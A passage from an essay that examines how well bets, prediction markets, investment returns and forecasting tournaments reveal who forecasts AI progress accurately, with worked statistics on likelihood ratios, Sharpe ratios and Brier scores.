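Besiroglu's remedy was to settle a long bet every few years based on what the bettors then believe. He described it with five-year periods in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), and he and Barnett offered a two-year version with their milestones bet.

Suppose Mia gives transformative AI by 2040 a 60% chance and Jon gives it 20%. Mia agrees to buy 100 tickets from Jon at 40 cents each, and each will pay $1 if it arrives in time. The procedure after two years is as follows:

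1. Mia and Jon each tell an intermediary their current probability, and the intermediary announces both numbers together. Mia has come down to 50% and Jon to 10%, so the average is 30%.
2. Either of them can end the bet. The tickets have lost 10 cents each, so Mia pays Jon $10.
3. If they continue, each has to accept further bets at the probability they have just reported, on whichever side the other chooses.

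The last step is meant to keep them honest. If Mia reported 90%, the average would be 50%, and she would receive $10 instead of paying $10, a gain of $20. But Jon could then make her buy more tickets at 90 cents, which she thinks are worth 50 cents. If he can sell her 100, she expects to lose $40 on them, more than she gains by lying. If he can sell her only 20, she expects to lose just $8, so she still benefits from the lie. A false report moves the average by half as much as it moves the price of the new tickets, so in this example the new bet has to be more than half the size of the old one to deter lying. Besiroglu asked for "a non-trivial fraction". People who wanted a small bet may therefore end up with a much larger one.

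A reader pointed out that money can change hands even if nobody learns anything. If Jon had started at 35%, the average of his and Mia's estimates would have been 47.5%. With tickets at 40 cents, he would owe her $7.50 after two years even if neither of them changed their mind. Besiroglu answered, correctly, that favorable odds give someone an advantage in any bet, but an ordinary bet pays them only if the event happens. Another reader doubted that two people would move closer to the truth if nothing testable happened in the meantime, and advised them to look for events in the next few years about which they disagree. This is probably the better plan if such events exist, but Besiroglu designed his procedure for people who have looked and found none.

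Traders on an exchange can sell before the bet settles. Someone who buys "Yes" at 10 cents and sells at 25 cents a year later has more than doubled their money. But they need to find a buyer, which is hard in a market as thin as the one for the Seahawks, and they are also betting on what other people will believe. The Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year. If that forecast had been a traded price, anyone who bought before the change could have sold at a large profit, even though January 2026 turned out to be too early.

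Forecasters can avoid trading if someone rewards them for predicting what a panel will think later. For example, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040 might be scored against the panel's estimate two years later. If the panel says 60%, the squared error is 0.01. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* explores a similar idea for AI models, because a model that forecasts well a week or two ahead may do much worse over three months, even though its reasoning looks just as convincing.

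Scoring forecasts against a later panel is only as reliable as that panel. A forecaster who believes 20% but expects the panel to say 60% gets the best score by saying 60%. Organizers can score each panel against the next, until the last panel is close enough to the event to know the answer, and some forecasters have suggested linking prediction markets this way. But five years of linked prices can agree with one another and all be wrong. A trader who spots the mistake can't count on profiting from a one-year contract, because it pays according to next year's price, which may be just as wrong. To profit from being right, they have to keep betting until the final market settles, five years later.

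## What bets and returns reveal about calibration

How much a settled bet should change our opinion of the two forecasters depends on the probabilities they gave beforehand. Most bets on AI justify only a small change, though people usually treat the winner as the better forecaster.

### The evidence in a single result

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 5%. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 4 to 1 in favor of the first forecaster, because 20% is four times 5%. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is only 1.19 to 1 in favor of the second, who gave that outcome 95% while the first gave it 80%. An observer who started out undecided between the two should become 80% confident in the first forecaster if the event happens, but only 54% confident in the second if it doesn't.

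Long-shot bets therefore usually provide little evidence about whose forecast was better. It takes about eight independent non-events to outweigh one event. If US growth stays ordinary through 2033, Moll will win his bet with MacAskill, which breaks even at 20%. But even if Moll's probability was 1% and MacAskill's was 20%, the result would favor Moll's forecast by only 1.24 to 1.

Two forecasters learn more from an event that at least one of them considers likely:

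| The two forecasts | If the event happens, it favors the higher by | If not, the lower gains by |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 5% | 4 to 1 | 1.19 to 1 |
| 50% and 5% | 10 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 80% and 40% | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Evidence builds up over many bets because the likelihood ratios from independent results multiply. Suppose one forecaster always says 20% and another always says 5%. For the evidence to favor the correct forecaster by 20 to 1, it takes about 21 bets on average if 20% is right and about 32 if 5% is right.

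Measuring calibration also takes many forecasts. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of ten independent events, anywhere from zero to four of them could easily happen. With 100 such events, between 12 and 28 would usually happen.

Few people have made 100 bets on AI, and the bets people have made tend to win or lose together. If n forecasts are equally likely to succeed and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is about as informative as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.3, thirty forecasts are about as informative as three independent ones. The sixteen predictions that Dubach scored from Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay may have been correlated in this way. The hits were about technology and infrastructure and the misses were about politics and the economy, so they may be closer to one success and one failure than to sixteen separate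 results.

### How long an investment record has to be

Investors often summarize a record by its Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return above the safe interest rate divided by the volatility. The statistical strength of the record is roughly

Sharpe ratio × √years

A score of 2 is a common threshold because an investor with no skill would reach it only about 2% of the time. An investor with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years to reach it, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs sixteen.

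Kreutter's six companies from the 2023 LessWrong dialogue did much better. A forum reader who had worked at a hedge fund put their Sharpe ratio at 2.0, compared with less than 1 for the AI fund IRBO. Over about a year, a ratio of 2 just reaches the threshold.

But this compares the companies with cash, which the US market as a whole also beat easily in that period. In 2024 the S&P 500 returned about 25% with a volatility of about 13%, while cash earned 5%, so the index had a ratio of about 1.5. The six companies returned 60% a year, which at a ratio of 2 implies a volatility of 27.5%. An investor who borrowed to hold the index at that volatility would have earned about 47%. The remaining 13 percentage points are the return from choosing the right companies. If this gap varies by 20 points from year to year, reaching a score of 2 would take over nine years.

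The right comparison depends on what the investor claimed. Someone who said that AI would lift technology shares should compare those shares with the whole market. Someone who claimed to know which technology companies would benefit should compare those companies with the rest of the sector. Investors should choose the comparison before buying, because afterwards a successful investor can always find some index that did worse.

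Survivorship bias makes old records look better than they should. If 100 people with no skill choose independent portfolios, the best of them will typically score about 2.5 after a year. Few readers would have gone back to the 2023 dialogue if its six companies had done badly.

### Luck and borrowing at Situational Awareness

Investors also tend to hear about a fund when its record is at its best. Shortly before the crash of July 2026, Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn* reported gains of more than 1,000% since launch. Spreading each half-year's gain evenly over its two quarters gives the fund a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 and a score of 3 for the six quarters to June 2026. Luck alone would produce a score that high about once in 700 tries. Adding the third quarter of 2026 cuts the ratio to 1.3 and the score to 1.8. The formula is unreliable for a fund that borrows heavily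 to hold a few similar shares, because such a fund can look excellent until a single bad quarter.

Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, argues that the fund's gain in the first half of 2026 was a bad sign. Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, imagines an AI portfolio that really beats cash by 40% a year, with volatility of 50%. Its manager should use leverage of 1.6 under the Kelly rule, and the fund would then typically grow by 17% in half a year. A half-year gain of 439% would occur less than once a century.

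A manager who borrows more has a better chance of such a gain, with or without skill:

| Leverage | Chance of gaining at least 439% in six months if the shares beat cash by 40% a year | Chance if they only match cash |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 6% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 9% | 3% |

The table assumes constant leverage and leaves out margin calls. At a leverage of 3, a skilled manager is about 3.5 times as likely as an unskilled one to make a gain this large. A skilled manager is about 17 times as likely to make it at a leverage of 3 as at 1.6. The 439% gain was therefore some evidence of skill, but much stronger evidence of high leverage.

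Even real skill at picking shares wouldn't confirm the forecast of superintelligence. Brown writes that South Korea's main share index more than doubled in the year to 22 June 2026, and that households there borrowed record amounts to buy shares in Samsung and SK Hynix. To make that bet, they needed only to expect demand for memory chips to keep rising. If a boom in chip shares is 60% likely under short AI timelines and 50% likely under long ones, the boom favors short timelines by only 1.2 to 1.

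Losses are similarly weak evidence against a forecast. Brown and a co-author studied the investors who bet against US subprime mortgages between 2005 and 2008, and concluded that foreseeing the crash was the easy part. The positions cost money for years, and Michael Burry's clients almost forced him to abandon his bet before it paid off. Some of the most lasting fortunes went to people who bought after the crash, including David Tepper, whose hedge fund returned 120% in 2009.

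### Scored forecasts about AI

In a forecasting tournament, everyone answers the same questions and the organizers score wrong answers as well as right ones. The largest tournament on threats to humanity took place in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers.

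Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Favors the experts by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 to 1 |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 to 1 |

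If the four results were independent, they would together favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same rapid progress in language models, so the true figure could be as low as 3 to 1.

Over all 38 questions, though, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may simply expect fast progress in their own fields, which would explain why they did better than the superforecasters on AI and worse on climate technology.

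Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that extended existing trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat that formula. People with good short-run scores didn't share a particular view on the risk of extinction, so we can't use the scores to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. The next large group of questions settles in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given the correct outcome only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did.

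The institute has since set up a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Aigazine puts the panel's figure for 2030 at 20%. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. If the experts had spread their 20% evenly over the years to 2030, they would have given the first year only about 4%.

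The panel was also too cautious about the length of tasks that AI can complete. In spring 2026, panelists predicted the longest software task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 at the start of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

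These experts nevertheless have long timelines. They give an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the median to about 2057. The question resolves when most panelists agree that AGI exists, so strictly speaking the experts are forecasting the panel's later opinions. Questions like this are easy to misdescribe. Readers found an error of this kind in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected it.

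A survey of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals with short timelines, came closer. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
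| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were too high on only one of the five benchmarks, and were furthest off on revenue and public concern. An out-of-date starting figure for OpenAI explains part of the revenue miss, but even people who expected revenue to triple from the correct figure would have fallen well short. This miss matters to investors because a trade depends more directly on revenue than on benchmark scores. People who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected this later, so a year of good forecasts didn't show which group had the better timeline.

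Good forecasters are hard to tell from average ones, even in a large tournament. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites average Brier scores of 0.096 for superforecasters and about 0.121 for the general public, a gap of 0.025. If the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15, the average gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 144 independent questions. Metaculus compared AI systems with professional human forecasters every quarter from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The humans did better each time, but *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the difference in the last quarter of 2024 was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

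### Forecasts over five years or more

Past long-range forecasts should be a better guide to whether anyone can predict transformative AI, but few of them are usable. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found very few. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, and many made statements that nobody could check. One predicted in 1964 that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess program would count. Researchers also rarely had a simple baseline to compare the forecasts with. Nobody seems to have checked even the best-known studies afterward, so forecasters had little reason to be careful.

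Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, had collected some forecasts without most of these faults. In Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, the researchers scored predictions that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each person gave probabilities that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also predicted changes to national borders:

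| Average Brier score | Experts on the topic | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The experts on nuclear weapons did clearly better than the others, while the experts on borders did not. Both groups became less accurate over longer periods, and accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast for borders.

Calibration explains almost none of the nuclear experts' advantage. A Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term, which is lower for people who can tell which events will happen. The calibration error was tiny for both groups, 0.002 and 0.003. A person can be perfectly calibrated by giving every country the average probability, but that doesn't show which countries are more likely to test weapons. The experts did better because they gave higher probabilities to the countries that went on to test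 them.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Only three countries declared themselves nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so the result depends on a few events, each shared by several forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose topics that change slowly, while transformative AI would be a sharp break with the past.

Their results on nuclear war are closer to the problem AI forecasters face. The nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Since nobody did, the experts scored better. A single nuclear attack would have reversed the ranking, with average scores of 0.85 for the experts and 0.73 for the others (lower is better). People who dismiss explosive growth or extinction can likewise build an excellent record for years, until one of those events happens.

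### Does betting improve judgment?

Money doesn't seem to be essential for accurate forecasting, though supporters of betting plausibly argue that people think harder when they have something to lose. In the 2003 American football season, the play-money exchange NewsFutures predicted games about as well as TradeSports, where people bet real money. In a US government tournament in the early 2010s, weighted averages of scored forecasts beat a play-money market on the same questions. The organizers gave more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts, which may explain the advantage.

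The evidence on AI is more limited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023 to predict benchmark scores. Steinhardt's forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd, who compete for points, were the best calibrated. The superforecasters on Hypermind, a site that offers prize money, underestimated progress the most. The groups differed in many ways besides pay, so the contest can't show that prizes made the forecasts worse, but prizes didn't make up for a poor understanding of AI.

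Much of the benefit of a bet may come from writing its terms. Moll and MacAskill found loopholes while drafting theirs, and Barnett might have noticed how easy some of his milestones were if he had examined the tests before making his offer. Anyone can work out terms this carefully without staking money, though perhaps few would.

Bets are also a biased sample of what people believe. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and 100 people give estimates ranging from 2% to 30%. If someone offers a bet that breaks even at 20%, only people who put the chance above 20% will want to back the event, and all of them have overestimated it. They will lose more often than they expect, even if the 100 estimates average 10%. Having spare money and liking publicity also make people more likely to bet, but don't make them good forecasters.

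Someone who has bet in public may find it harder to change their mind. Barnett and Besiroglu are counterexamples, since both conceded years before the deadline and Barnett shortened his timelines. Aschenbrenner made bolder forecasts after his fund's losses. That could be stubbornness or a fair reading of AI progress, and we can't tell which from the losses.

### A record that others could judge

According to *季虧65%仍喊多 AI股神信件點名輸家* (黃, 2026), Aschenbrenner wrote in his November letter that either the fund or the market would prove badly wrong within a year. Share prices alone won't show which was wrong, since they could rise because interest rates fall, or crash while AI advances exactly as he predicted.

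Specific forecasts would be a better test, but accounts of them differ. An unconfirmed copy of the letter reportedly gives a 50% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by June 2027. In another account, the letter predicts that Claude will be doing half of Anthropic's research and development by then. If Claude is doing 60% of the work by that date, only the second forecast will have come true.

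An investor can avoid such confusion by writing down a probability for each step between AI progress and profit. Tetlock and colleagues show why the steps matter with two hypothetical forecasters in 1997. One gives North Korea's government a 20% chance of surviving ten years, and a 90% chance of getting nuclear weapons if it does. The other gives it a 90% chance of surviving, and a 20% chance of getting the weapons if it does. Both put the chance of a surviving, nuclear-armed government at 18%, but at least one of them badly misunderstands North Korea.

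Suppose an investor buys a chipmaker's shares at the start of 2027 and records these probabilities, each assuming that the claims above it come true:

| By the end of 2028 | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do most of a software engineer's job | 60% | Yes |
| Cloud companies spend twice as much on chips as in 2026 | 70% | Yes |
| The chipmaker's profit margin stays above 50% | 50% | No |
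| Its shares at least double | 70% | Not scored |

The investor gave all four together about a 15% chance and lost money. The record shows that they were right about AI and spending, but that competition cut the chipmaker's profits, which they had thought as likely as not. The Brier scores for these three forecasts are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.25, respectively. Another investor could lose just as much because AI stalled, or make money despite the stall. Expert surveys already cover some of these links. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes a round of questions about technology companies' valuations and infrastructure as well as AI research.

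The record should include the expected path of prices, because the results of an investor who borrows depend on it. For example, a manager planning to use 4x leverage should write down how likely the shares are to fall 25% within the year, since a fall that large would wipe out the fund.

Forecasts for the next 6 to 24 months are useful because the investor can learn from them in time. They should cover events to which short and long timelines assign very different probabilities, such as 80% and 40%. The AI Futures Project regularly updates its timelines, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that originally used the length of coding tasks AI can complete to forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Readers can check the task lengths long before a company reaches that point.

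A complete record also lists the bets the investor turned down, the index they chose for comparison, and the reason for each sale, recorded on the day of the sale. They might sell because a forecast failed, the price reached its target, or they needed the money. If they sold at a loss because a lender demanded cash, the loss is evidence about the size of the position but provides almost none about their AI timeline.
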